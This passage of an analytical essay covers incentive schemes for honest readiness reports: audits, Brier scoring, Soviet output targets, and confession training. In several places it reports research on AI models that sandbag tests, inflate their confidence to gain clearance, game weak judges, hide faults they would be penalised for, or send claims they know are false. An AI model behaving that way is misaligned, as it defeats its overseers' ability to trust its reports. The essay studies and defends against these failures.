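Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme can both use fewer audits and be less generous while meeting three conditions: honesty is always the agent's best choice, an honest agent never gets less than its true readiness, and no agent gets less than −x. Let g be the most that a liar can expect under some other scheme. Honest agents must then get at least g too, or they would lie. To keep a false claim of t from being worth more than g, the principal must audit that claim with probability at least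 (t − g)/(t + x). The other scheme therefore needs at least as many audits and is at least as generous.

The scheme works better when few agents are at the extremes. For scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that a teacher could keep the average excess below 5% of the grade by verifying only 20% of students, even with x = 0. The teacher doesn't need to know the distribution of scores in advance. With n students, if the teacher sets each student's cutoff using the other students' reports, the average excess is at most 1/n above its target.

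The formula also applies to a principal who gives either full clearance or none. Setting t = 1 and g = 0 makes the audit rate 1/(1 + x), where x is the penalty relative to the value of clearance. If being caught is nine times as bad for the agent as clearance is good, the principal needs to audit one in ten agents who say "ready". If an agent caught lying only loses its clearance, the principal has to audit every agent who says "ready".

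### Penalties that matter and audits that happen

The penalty has to influence the agent making the report. Mohamadi and colleagues found that an AI system may not respond to a penalty that appears only in its instructions. If a model does not respond to the stated penalty, the principal should calculate the audit rate as if the penalty were 0, or train the model with a penalty it does respond to.

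In theory, a tiny audit rate is enough if the penalty is very large. But the law may forbid such a penalty, or managers may be unwilling to impose it on someone they work with. The threat doesn't deter agents who know the principal will never carry it out.

The principal must also be willing to keep auditing. If the scheme works, nobody lies and every audit confirms the report, so the audits can look like a waste of money. If the principal quietly halves them, then with g = 0.5 and x = 0, the audit rate for a report of 0.9 falls from 44% to 22%. A false report of 0.9 is then worth 0.7 on average instead of 0.5, so any agent that notices the change and whose readiness is below 0.7 gains by making one.

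A principal can guard against this by committing in advance, for instance by giving an independent office its own audit budget or drawing names in public. The raters of Afghan units worked for five years without an independent evaluation, so they had little reason to expect an audit to expose an inflated rating.

### When the audit can be wrong

The scheme assumes that an audit reveals the agent's exact readiness. But readiness is the probability of success, and a single trial shows only whether the agent succeeded that time. An agent that truthfully reports 0.9 will still fail one trial in ten on average.

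Suppose the principal uses the same audit rates, with g = 0.5 and x = 0, but audits by running one trial and gives a grade of 0 if the agent fails. An honest agent at 0.9 expects a grade of 0.86, less than the 0.9 it deserves. An agent at 0.8 expects 0.74 if it tells the truth and 0.82 if it claims 0.9. Some honest agents get a 0 through bad luck, and a small exaggeration raises the expected grade because an agent slightly below 0.9 usually passes the trial.

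Honest mistakes cause a similar problem even if the audit is perfect. An agent that sincerely believes its readiness is 0.9, when it is really 0.8, gets the same penalty as one that knowingly reports the same false number. Since people and AI systems often overestimate themselves, a principal who follows the original rule exactly will punish many agents that weren't trying to deceive.

Meir and colleagues offer a different scheme for noisy audits. An agent that reports r gets an audit with probability r. If there is no audit, its grade is r + 1/4. If there is one, its grade is 2s − 3/4, where s is its audit result, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent whose true readiness is t then expects

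r(2t − 3/4) + (1 − r)(r + 1/4) = t² + 1/4 − (r − t)².

The last term is zero if the report is true and lowers the expected grade if the report is too high or too low, so the scheme is a form of proper scoring rule. The principal doesn't have to decide whether an agent lied, because the grade depends on the audit result and exaggeration lowers it on average.

An honest agent's expected grade, t² + 1/4, is never below t, but ensuring honesty now takes more auditing. If readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the principal has to audit half of all agents and gives grades that are about 0.08 too high on average. It must also be able to impose a grade as low as −0.75. With perfect audits, the same maximum penalty and the same average excess, the original scheme would need to audit only about 11% of agents.

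Allowing larger penalties also reduces the excess in noisy schemes. But if the lowest possible grade is 0, Meir and colleagues conjecture that the principal can do no better than mix two crude methods: auditing everyone, or auditing nobody and giving everyone the top grade. A principal with noisy tests and no real penalties may therefore have to test nearly everyone.

### Does asking add anything to a test?

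A principal that tests every agent might also ask each one how ready it is and combine the answer with the test score, as companies do when they ask employees for a self-appraisal before a promotion decision. *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification* (Silva, 2024) studies when this helps. In its model, the employee knows their own ability and always wants the promotion, and the employer sees an imperfect measure of that ability, such as a sales record.

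Silva proves that asking agents about their ability adds nothing to testing them when ability has only one dimension and better agents tend to score higher. The employer could use the answers only to offer different agents different rules for turning scores into promotions, but in this case any rule that appeals to capable agents also appeals to the others.

For example, suppose ready agents score high on a test 80% of the time and unready agents 30% of the time, and the principal clears everyone with a high score. The principal considers offering agents an alternative rule that clears low scorers with a small probability δ but refuses high scorers with a small probability ε.

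Choosing the alternative changes a ready agent's chance of clearance by 0.2δ − 0.8ε, which is an improvement only if δ is more than 4ε. It changes an unready agent's chance by 0.7δ − 0.3ε, which is an improvement if δ is more than about 0.43ε. Any offer that attracts ready agents will therefore attract unready ones even more strongly. Ready agents stand out by scoring high, and a rule that gives weight to low scores doesn't help them do that.

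The result depends on the agent wanting to be cleared regardless of its ability. If an agent would lose a lot by failing, or is honest anyway, its own report may still add information beyond what a test shows.

### Letting the agent choose the test

Asking becomes useful when there is more than one way to be ready. Suppose a team can restore a failed payments system either by repairing the code or by rebuilding the system from backups, so a team good at either is ready. Of 200 teams, 50 are good at repairing, 50 are good at rebuilding and 100 are good at neither. The principal has a test for each skill. Teams with the skill pass its test 90% of the time, and teams without it pass 20% of the time.

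The principal gains 1 if it clears a ready team and loses 3 if it clears an unready one, so its threshold is 0.75.

| Method | Ready teams that get clearance (of 100) | Unready teams that get clearance (of 100) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at random, clear if passed | 55 | 20 | −5 |
| Both tests, clear if at least one passed | 92 | 36 | −16 |
| Both tests, clear only if both passed | 18 | 4 | 6 |
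| Team chooses one test, clear if passed | 90 | 20 | 30 |

Letting the teams choose their test works by far the best, even though it uses half as many tests as giving both. A team that is good at repairing will choose the repair test, because it would pass the other only 20% of the time. An unready team has the same low chance with either. The principal learns from the choice where to look for evidence of readiness. Without that information, a pass on one test and a failure on the other could come from a specialist or from a lucky team with neither skill.

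The principal doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. Of the 110 teams that pass the test they chose, 90 are ready, or 82%. This is above the threshold, so the principal will want to clear them after the test. It will also want to refuse the 90 teams that fail, since only 10 of them are ready.

Silva describes a more general scheme in which a worker can choose between "evaluation tracks". One track is based on every measure of performance, and each of the others is based on only one skill. Specialists choose the track for their best skill, and capable workers with more balanced skills stay with the general one. Silva shows that, under fairly broad conditions, an employer can set the standards so that specialists are more likely to be promoted, without raising any unsuitable worker's chances.

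The tests must be about equally hard for unready agents to pass. If teams with neither skill could pass the rebuilding test half the time, they would all choose it. Fifty of them would then pass, as would 45 teams that were good at rebuilding, so fewer than half of the teams that passed this test would be ready.

An agent may also know who can best judge it. In Silva's example, an author submits a paper to a journal and knows which referee understands the subject. The other referees' opinions are unrelated to the paper's quality. If even the author of a weak paper would prefer the capable referee, the editor does best to let the author choose the referee and then follow that referee's advice.

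Asking the agent can help even with a single skill if the test's errors are unrelated to how good the agent is. Suppose there are five levels of ability and an agent is ready at level 3 or above. A testing laboratory reports the true level 60% of the time. Otherwise, because of mix-ups, it reports one of the other four levels at random, each with a 10% chance.

If the principal clears every agent that the laboratory rates at level 3 or above, it clears 80% of ready agents and 30% of unready ones. Suppose instead that it first asks agents to state their level, and clears only those that claim level 3 or above and whose claim matches the laboratory's rating. A ready agent tells the truth, because its true level has a 60% chance of matching and any other level has a 10% chance. An unready agent has to overstate its level to be cleared, and any such claim has only a 10% chance of matching.

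If half of all agents are ready, 73% of those cleared under the first rule are ready, compared with 86% under the second. A principal with a threshold of 75% should therefore use the second rule, or refuse everyone if only the first is available. An agent could exaggerate, but the laboratory would then be unlikely to confirm its claim.

In all these cases, the agent has to answer before it knows its test result, because otherwise it would repeat that result if it was high enough. Asking "How good are you at this job?" invites every agent to give the top answer, but asking "Which part of the job should we test you on?" can get a useful answer even from an agent that would say anything to get clearance.

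### What passing and failing prove

An agent can fail a test on purpose, but it usually can't pass a good one without the ability being tested. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a theory of how to manage AI agents whose abilities and aims are unknown. A more capable agent can imitate a less capable one, but not the reverse. A pass therefore shows that the agent has at least the ability the test requires, while a failure doesn't show that it lacks it.

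A pass is strong evidence that an agent is capable, but not proof, because incapable agents sometimes pass by luck. Suppose capable agents pass a test 90% of the time if they try, incapable ones pass it 5% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. If everyone tries, 95% of the agents that pass are capable, as are 10% of those that fail. If 30% of capable agents fail deliberately, those figures become 93% and 28%. Deliberate failure therefore barely changes how strongly a pass indicates capability, but it nearly triples the chance that an agent that failed could have done the task.

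Passing a test shows ability only for the task and conditions that the test covered. It doesn't show that the agent will use that ability as the principal wants. Bergemann and colleagues treat an agent's ability and its preferences as separate unknowns, and a test of ability provides direct evidence only about ability.

Agents have a reason to fail deliberately if a low score brings them something they want. A soldier may do badly on a fitness test to avoid being sent abroad. Bergemann and colleagues study an AI agent whose score determines the limit on its actions, such as how much money it may spend. The agent could pretend to be less capable to get a looser limit, so the designer must never give a lower score a looser limit than a higher one.

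This rule has no downside for the designer if more capable agents also have aims closer to the designer's. The designer would want to give more capable agents looser limits anyway, and agents have no reason to hide their ability. Testing then works as well as if the designer knew each agent's ability from the start.

If more capable agents have worse aims, the designer may want to restrict the strongest ones most. Suppose the designer wants to let a weak agent spend up to $600 and a strong one up to $500. The strong agent can get the $600 limit by deliberately failing the harder questions. Bergemann and colleagues find that when aims worsen steadily with ability, the designer can do no better than set the same limit for every agent, so the test doesn't help the designer choose the limit.

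## Rewarding accurate reports

A principal can also record the agent's forecast and, after the task, reward the agent according to how accurate the forecast was. Nobody has to inspect the agent's work. With the right reward formula, the agent earns the most on average by reporting what it believes.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier published such a formula for weather forecasts in 1950. An agent reports a probability of success, r, and the outcome counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent loses the square of the difference between r and the outcome. After reporting 0.9, it loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

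If the true probability of success is p, the average loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p, so truthfully reporting p gives the smallest loss.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. An agent with a 70% chance of success loses 0.21 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

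The difference must be squared to make telling the truth the agent's best choice. If the agent lost the unsquared difference between its report and the outcome, its average loss at p = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4r. It would lose 0.42 by telling the truth and 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so it would always claim certainty.

The score also rewards an agent for knowing which tasks it is likely to complete. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks. If it reports 0.5 every time, it loses 0.25 per task. If it can sort the tasks into those with a 90% chance of success and those with a 10% chance, and reports those chances, it loses an average of 0.09 per task.

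But the formula rewards an agent for reporting its belief, so it doesn't correct overconfidence. It also penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. Overstating by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the average loss, and a modest reward for being believed can outweigh that.

### Managers who forecast their own output

Similar formulas work for quantities. Soviet planners needed to know in advance what each factory would produce, because other factories depended on its output. Managers who earned bonuses for beating a target had a reason to ask for a low one. A reform that began in 1971 made the bonus depend on the target itself as well as on performance against it. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the reform in 1976 (*The new Soviet incentive model*).

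The planners first set a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The manager could then choose a different target, and each unit added to the target raised the planned bonus by a fixed amount. At the end of the year, the manager gained a smaller amount for each unit above the chosen target and lost a larger amount for each unit below it.

Suppose those rates are 0.5 for raising the target, 0.2 for beating it and 0.8 for missing it. The tentative target is 90, with a bonus of 0 for meeting it, and the manager knows the factory will produce 100.

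| Target the manager chooses | Bonus for raising the target | Adjustment at the end of the year | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 110 | 10 | −8 | 2 |

The manager does best by choosing the true figure, but this depends on the order of the rates. If beating the target paid 0.6 per unit, the manager would earn 6 by understating the figure as 90. If missing the target cost only 0.4 per unit, the manager would earn 6 by overstating it as 110.

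A manager who is unsure what output will be has to weigh setting the target too low against setting it too high. Raising the target by one unit adds 0.5 to the planned bonus. If output exceeds the target, the reward for beating it shrinks by 0.2, so the manager is 0.3 better off. If output falls short, the penalty grows by 0.8, so the manager is 0.3 worse off. Because this gain and loss are equal, the manager does best on average by choosing a target with a 50% chance of being met.

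In general, the chance of meeting the chosen target is

(rate for missing − rate for raising) / (rate for missing − rate for beating).

The principal can get a more cautious forecast by raising the penalty for each unit by which the factory misses its target. If that penalty is 3.2 instead of 0.8, the manager will choose a target that the factory has a 90% chance of meeting. Weitzman recommends setting the rates in proportion to how much the planners gain from a promised unit, how much they gain from an unexpected extra unit, and how much they lose from an unexpected shortfall of one unit.

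A manager can also work harder to meet their own forecast. If the manager would give up 0.6 to avoid the effort of making up a missing unit, making it up is better than losing 0.8. The manager will then choose a target that ordinary effort has only a 25% chance of meeting, and make up any shortfall. The planners get a more ambitious target and can also rely on it more.

Like the Brier score, this scheme can't correct an honest mistake. A manager as optimistic as the students who finished their theses later than they predicted would choose too high a target. Weitzman also mentions reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, and he declined to judge the reform before seeing how it worked in practice.

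Companies face the same problem with sales staff, who often know more about the market than head office does. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) compares a scheme by Gonik with a menu of contracts. Such a menu could offer a salesperson either fixed pay of 5 plus 0.1 per sale, or 0.2 per sale with no fixed pay. The second contract pays more only above 50 sales, so someone who chooses it probably expects to sell more than 50.

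### When good results raise the next target

These schemes work less well if the principal uses this year's result to set next year's target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice almost universal in economic planning. A manager then has to weigh a higher bonus now against a harder target later.

Suppose the factory in the example can produce 100 every year. If the tentative target stays at 90 for five years, an honest manager earns 5 a year, or 25 in total. If the planners instead reset it each year to the previous year's output, the manager earns 5 in the first year and nothing after that.

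A manager who targets and produces 90 for four years, then 100 in the fifth, also earns 5. The factory produces 40 fewer units, and the manager probably has an easier time. If bonuses can't fall below zero, the manager can earn even more by having a very bad year. Producing 80 in the first year earns nothing but lowers the next target to 80, so producing 100 in the second year earns 10.

The Soviet reform reduced this problem by fixing the tentative targets and rates for five years at a time, but managers could still expect good results to count against them in the next plan.

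The same effect can lead a unit to understate its readiness. If reporting "ready" brings a harder mission but no more pay or equipment, a capable unit has a reason to hide some of its ability. The principal can weaken this motive by basing expectations on the results of comparable units instead of the unit's own past results.

It is hard to measure how often managers hold back for this reason. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers and executives based on nine annual surveys, shows that tests in earlier research could give false positives. It proposes testing instead whether good past results lead managers to see their targets as harder to meet.

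### When the same report decides clearance

A forecaster whose only reward is the Brier score has no reason to exaggerate. But an agent asking for clearance usually wants to get it, and the principal usually decides based on the same report. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the number an agent reports affects both its accuracy score and its chance of clearance.

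In the simplest version of their model, the principal clears every agent that reports at least a cutoff c. Clearance is worth v to the agent, measured on the same scale as the Brier score. An agent with true readiness p, below c, has two sensible choices. It can tell the truth and be refused, or report exactly c. Compared with telling the truth, reporting c gains v and loses (c − p)². The agent therefore exaggerates when

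v > (c − p)², or equivalently c − p < √v.

A v of 0.04 is a small reward, since the largest possible Brier loss is 1, but with it every agent up to 0.2 below the cutoff reports the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, all agents with a readiness between 0.5 and 0.7 report 0.7 and get clearance.

The principal could use the agents' results to detect exaggeration, but this takes many cases. Lovén and colleagues use a standard bound under which about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.2, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss. Detecting an exaggeration of 0.1 could take about 600.

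A more gradual rule doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent's chance of clearance equals its report. With v = 0.04, every agent reports 0.02 more than its true readiness, up to a maximum of 1. The principal can subtract the 0.02 to recover the true readiness, but the rule still clears an agent with a readiness of 0.3 about a third of the time and refuses one with a readiness of 0.9 about 8% of the time. Lovén and colleagues prove that no linear rule can clear exactly the agents the principal wants to clear.

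### Raising the cutoff

Because the exaggeration is predictable, the principal can raise the cutoff to allow for it. Suppose it wants to clear agents with a readiness of at least 0.7, and v is 0.04. If it sets the cutoff at 0.9, an agent with a readiness of 0.7 is just willing to exaggerate by the 0.2 it needs to qualify. Agents between 0.7 and 0.9 also exaggerate, and those at 0.9 or above already qualify. Agents below 0.7 don't exaggerate, because they would lose more than v on the Brier score.

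| True readiness | Report with cutoff 0.7 | Cleared? | Report with cutoff 0.9 | Cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | No | 0.45 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.55 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.65 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

In general, the principal adds √v to its own threshold. If it gains 3 from a success and loses 7 from a failure, and all levels of readiness are equally common, this raises its average gain per agent it asks from 0.25 to 0.45.

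The raised cutoff can't be above 1, because no agent can report a probability higher than that. In this example, a principal with a threshold of 0.9 would need a cutoff of 1.1. Raising the cutoff works at that threshold only if v is at most 0.01. It is therefore least likely to work where failures are most harmful and the principal needs near certainty.

The principal also has to know v, which must be the same for every agent. Suppose it sets the cutoff at 0.9, but clearance is worth 0.09 to some agents and 0.01 to others. Those who value clearance more will get it at a readiness of 0.6 or above, and the others only at 0.8 or above. For an AI system, v depends on how its training weighted accuracy against being allowed to act, which a user may have no way of knowing.

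A developer who controls the training can reduce v directly. Giving accuracy four times as much weight lowers v from 0.04 to 0.01 and halves the range of agents that exaggerate. The model also assumes that the principal scores every report, including those from agents it refuses. In practice, the principal would have to give those agents a trial to see whether they succeed.

### What the second paper adds

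*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) extends the repair to every proper scoring rule. The principal sets the cutoff at the report where an agent exactly at the threshold would lose as much in accuracy as it would gain from clearance. With the Brier score, a threshold of 0.4 and a v of 0.09, the cutoff is 0.7, as in the earlier paper.

The principal doesn't need to know how common ready agents are. The cutoff depends only on the scoring rule, the principal's threshold and v.

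Switching to the logarithmic score can also keep the cutoff below 1. Under this rule, an agent loses −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. An agent that reports 1 and fails has an infinite loss, so some cutoff below 1 is always high enough. For a threshold of 0.6 and a v of 0.04 on the logarithmic scale, the cutoff is about 0.73.

Lovén and Tarkoma also offer a remedy for cases where the Brier score can't support a high enough cutoff. The principal clears a random share of the agents that report 1, and no others. With a threshold of 0.9 and a v of 0.04, it should clear a quarter of them. The chance of clearance is then worth 0.01 to an agent, which is what an agent with readiness 0.9 loses on average by reporting 1.

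This rule selects the right agents but turns away three quarters of them. It can still be better than clearing everyone who reports 1, because agents with a readiness as low as 0.8 would then report 1, and if all readiness levels are equally common, the principal would only break even. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open whether another rule would do better than the random one.

The cutoff doesn't have to be perfectly sharp, which helps if several reviewers apply it slightly differently. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, the chance of clearance could rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7, and the principal would still clear the right agents. If it rose more slowly, some agents would stop short of 0.7 and the principal would make mistakes near its threshold.

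Raising the cutoff improves the decision but leaves the reports inflated. With a cutoff of 0.9, agents with a readiness of 0.75 and 0.85 both report 0.9, so nobody can distinguish them by their reports. This is harmless if the principal uses the report only to decide on clearance, but not if a doctor uses it to choose a treatment or an insurer uses it to set a premium. Those principals need an honest report, so they have to remove the motive to exaggerate.

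### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested whether a combined score favours exaggerated confidence in a real model's answers. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 100 arithmetic, factual and programming questions up to 32 times each. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the pieces of text in each answer. They had tried asking the model to state its confidence, but it said 100% for 93% of the answers selected in that trial.

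A program then picked one answer to each question by a combined score: the Brier score for the answer's confidence, plus a bonus if the confidence reached a cutoff. The researchers tried all 540 combinations of six answer pool sizes, six bonuses, three cutoffs and five random seeds.

When the program chose from 32 answers without a bonus, the average Brier loss was 50% lower than when it had only one answer. With the largest bonus, the loss was 41% higher than with no bonus. For a cutoff of 0.7, the researchers looked at questions that the model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. With a bonus, 66% of the chosen answers to these questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer. The effect disappeared when the program chose at random.

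The researchers reached the same conclusions with two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. But the results are weak evidence about how AI systems behave. The program maximised the formula that the theory describes, so it was bound to favour answers above the cutoff. It also had information about which answers were correct. The experiment shows how large the effect can be on real answers, but nobody trained a model on the combined score.

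Training might not always teach a model to exaggerate. Suppose a model honestly reports 0.55 when the cutoff is 0.7. If it tries 0.6, it loses a little accuracy and gains nothing, so training pushes it back towards 0.55. Exaggerating increases its reward only if it happens to try at least 0.7.

### A separate reward for the report

Telling an agent to be honest may not be enough to get an accurate report. *Trilemma* (2026) studied AI agents whose task conflicted with telling the truth. Twenty of them acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false but sent it anyway, 18 of them after arguing away their doubt. Adding an instruction to be honest did not resolve the conflict.

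Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate part of the system make the report. This part is rewarded only for accuracy and gains nothing from clearance (v = 0), so it has no reason to exaggerate. But its honest report will be a poor guide unless it knows as much about the chance of success as the part that does the work.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the rewards within a single model. After answering the user, the model receives another message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each one and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

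During training, a second model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. That score never changes the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confession training a quarter of the time, giving the model an ordinary task but rewarding only its confession.

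OpenAI then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and other failures. On average, the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just of failures. For example, if the model failed in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed.

Even so, a report with no confession could be quite informative. If the model failed in 20% of cases and never confessed falsely, a clean report would raise the probability that it had followed its instructions from 80% to about 95%.

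### Why a model might confess

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of passing them with a trick, so training favours the trick. But once the model has used the trick, it can easily show how it did so, whereas a false denial has to convince the judge.

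Suppose the task and the confession are each worth 1 point, and the model has earned the task point with a trick. The judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time.

| Effect of admitting the trick | Average total if the model admits it | Average total if the model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps the point for the task | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The model loses the point for the task | 0.9 | 1.5 |

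When a model is rewarded separately for the task and for confessing, it does better by confessing, although the judge is easy to fool. If confessing loses it the task reward, it has a reason to lie, like a subordinate whose commander punishes people for saying they aren't ready.

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its true length. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing when the answers broke the rule.

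The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge also scored them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule. Barak and colleagues think this happened because a judge that can't count the words in every sentence can still check a specific admission that one sentence has the wrong number of words.

This result may not hold for faults that are harder to show. A model can point to a miscounted sentence, but it may have no simple way to prove that it chose a poor design or gave up too early. The judge might then find a confident denial just as convincing as an admission.

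### What confessions miss

A model can confess only to faults it recognises. OpenAI found that most failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training therefore helps with misreporting, but a principal still needs tests or past results to correct for overconfidence.

Barak and colleagues note that a confession might also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even if the model answers every question honestly. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may notice such a problem. In their comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than those that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests in the comparison involved identifying what had influenced an answer, which confessions aren't designed to reveal.

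Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to state clearly that it had broken an instruction. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most cases counted as misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

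A confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models that had learned from teacher models in which researchers had implanted hidden habits. The wording of the question greatly affected how often they confessed. One model whose teacher had no such habit still gave a specific and alarming "confession", with details that came largely from the question. These models hadn't had OpenAI's training, but the result suggests that a principal should also ask the same questions of a model known to have done nothing wrong.

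Confessions come after the work, so they can't prevent a fault, but they can still protect the principal if it reads them before releasing the work. OpenAI describes its study as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data, and has not shown that the method stays reliable with much more training.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could in theory make a model worse at its ordinary work, because it changes the weights the model uses for that work. Its method instead trains an honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch off while the model does its main task. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in using the same weights, because the model may have better access to its earlier reasoning when it confesses.

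### If confessions count against the model

Developers who learn about a fault from a confession will want to train the model not to repeat it. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions this way may make them less reliable. Training that rewards a model for confessing to fewer faults encourages it to hide faults as well as to behave better.

Even a small penalty for confessing can make lying the better strategy. In the example with the trick, the model gains 0.4 by confessing instead of denying, so a penalty of more than 0.4 for each confession in later training would outweigh that gain.

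The same danger arises when a principal uses confessions to decide on clearance. Refusing to release faulty work doesn't by itself give the model a reason to lie. But if users reject work that comes with an admission, and a developer later rewards the model for work that users accept, confessing lowers the model's reward for the task. The rewards for the task and for the confession are then no longer separate. To keep confessions honest, the developer has to keep decisions based on them out of the model's training.

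### Honesty that training leaves to chance

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran a different experiment from OpenAI's in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studying what happens when training doesn't reward honest reporting at all. They took a small model that had already learned to admit its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded it only for correct solutions.

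They repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of their failures that they reported ranged from 26% to 90%, averaging 63%, close to the starting model's 68%. Training on success alone therefore made the models' honesty unpredictable rather than consistently lower.

Very small differences in training could decide how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest range in eight such tests.

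Behaviour was much more stable when training specified it clearly. The researchers also taught models to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question." When no rule governed its use, the share of answers with the phrase varied from 0% to 90% between training runs. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This supports rewarding honest reports directly, though a visible marker is a much simpler cue than the model's own failure.

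Feng and colleagues also made reporting more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed, but this reduced the number of puzzles the smallest models solved. A principal who has checked how honestly a model reports its failures should repeat the check whenever the developer retrains it, even if its task scores haven't changed.

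## Extending authority in steps

A principal who deals with the same agent many times can reward honesty by continuing to trust the agent. An agent caught in a false report loses later clearances as well as the present one. The principal also sees how the agent performs and can give it more authority as its record grows. This works well with agents who want a long relationship, but an agent waiting for one large opportunity may behave just as well until that opportunity comes.

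### What future trust is worth

Suppose continued trust is worth 1 per period to an agent, from the next period on. The agent values each period at 0.9 times the one before it, because it is impatient or because the relationship might end. The trust is then worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

Suppose a contractor makes 1 a month from honest work and values the future income from it at 9. If every lie is discovered and ends the relationship, the contractor will lie only for a gain above 9, and so would turn down a fraud worth 5 but commit one worth 12. If the principal discovers only half of all lies, lying loses the contractor 4.5 on average, so the contractor would commit the fraud worth 5 too.

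Future trust is also worth less as the end of the relationship approaches.

| Periods of trust left after this one | Gain above which lying pays |
|---|---|
| No fixed end | 9.0 |
| 20 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 |

American commanders who rated their partner units "green" just before going home would not be there when the ratings proved wrong.

In theory, knowing which task is the last can undermine trust on all the earlier ones. Suppose both sides know that the agent is purely self-interested and that there will be exactly ten tasks. The agent will lie on the tenth if it gains from lying, so the principal won't trust it then. The agent therefore has no trust to protect on the ninth task, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier task, back to the first.

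Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, re-examined a game of this kind, in which a chain store faces possible competitors. They found that a little uncertainty about a player's payoffs is enough to make a reputation worth building. If the principal thinks the agent might be honest by nature, a self-interested agent has a reason to appear honest.

### Agents that build trust in order to use it

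The same motive can make a good record misleading. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a principal who must decide whether to trust an agent with unknown motives. The agent can show it is reliable only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An agent whose interests are opposed to the principal's can also do this, telling the truth while little is at stake and then using the trust it has built to deceive the principal when it has enough to gain from a lie.

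Suppose 100 agents each do a minor task and then, if the principal still trusts them, a major one. Seventy-two are reliable. The other 28 oppose the principal and gain nothing from honest work. They gain 1 if they betray the principal on the minor task, which ends the relationship, or 10 if they wait and betray the principal on the major one. The principal's clearance threshold is 0.9 for the major task and somewhat under 0.8 for the minor one.

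If the principal promotes everyone with a clean record, all 28 opposed agents behave well on the minor task and wait for promotion. A clean record is then uninformative, because 72% of the agents are reliable both before and after the task. If the principal never promotes anyone, the opposed agents have nothing to wait for and betray the principal at once. The remaining agents are then all reliable, so the principal is wrong to refuse to promote them.

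In equilibrium, 20 of the opposed agents betray the principal on the minor task and eight wait. That leaves 80 agents with clean records, of whom 72, or 90%, are reliable. At that rate the principal is indifferent between promoting them and not, and promotes them a tenth of the time. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to an opposed agent, the same as an immediate betrayal, so neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

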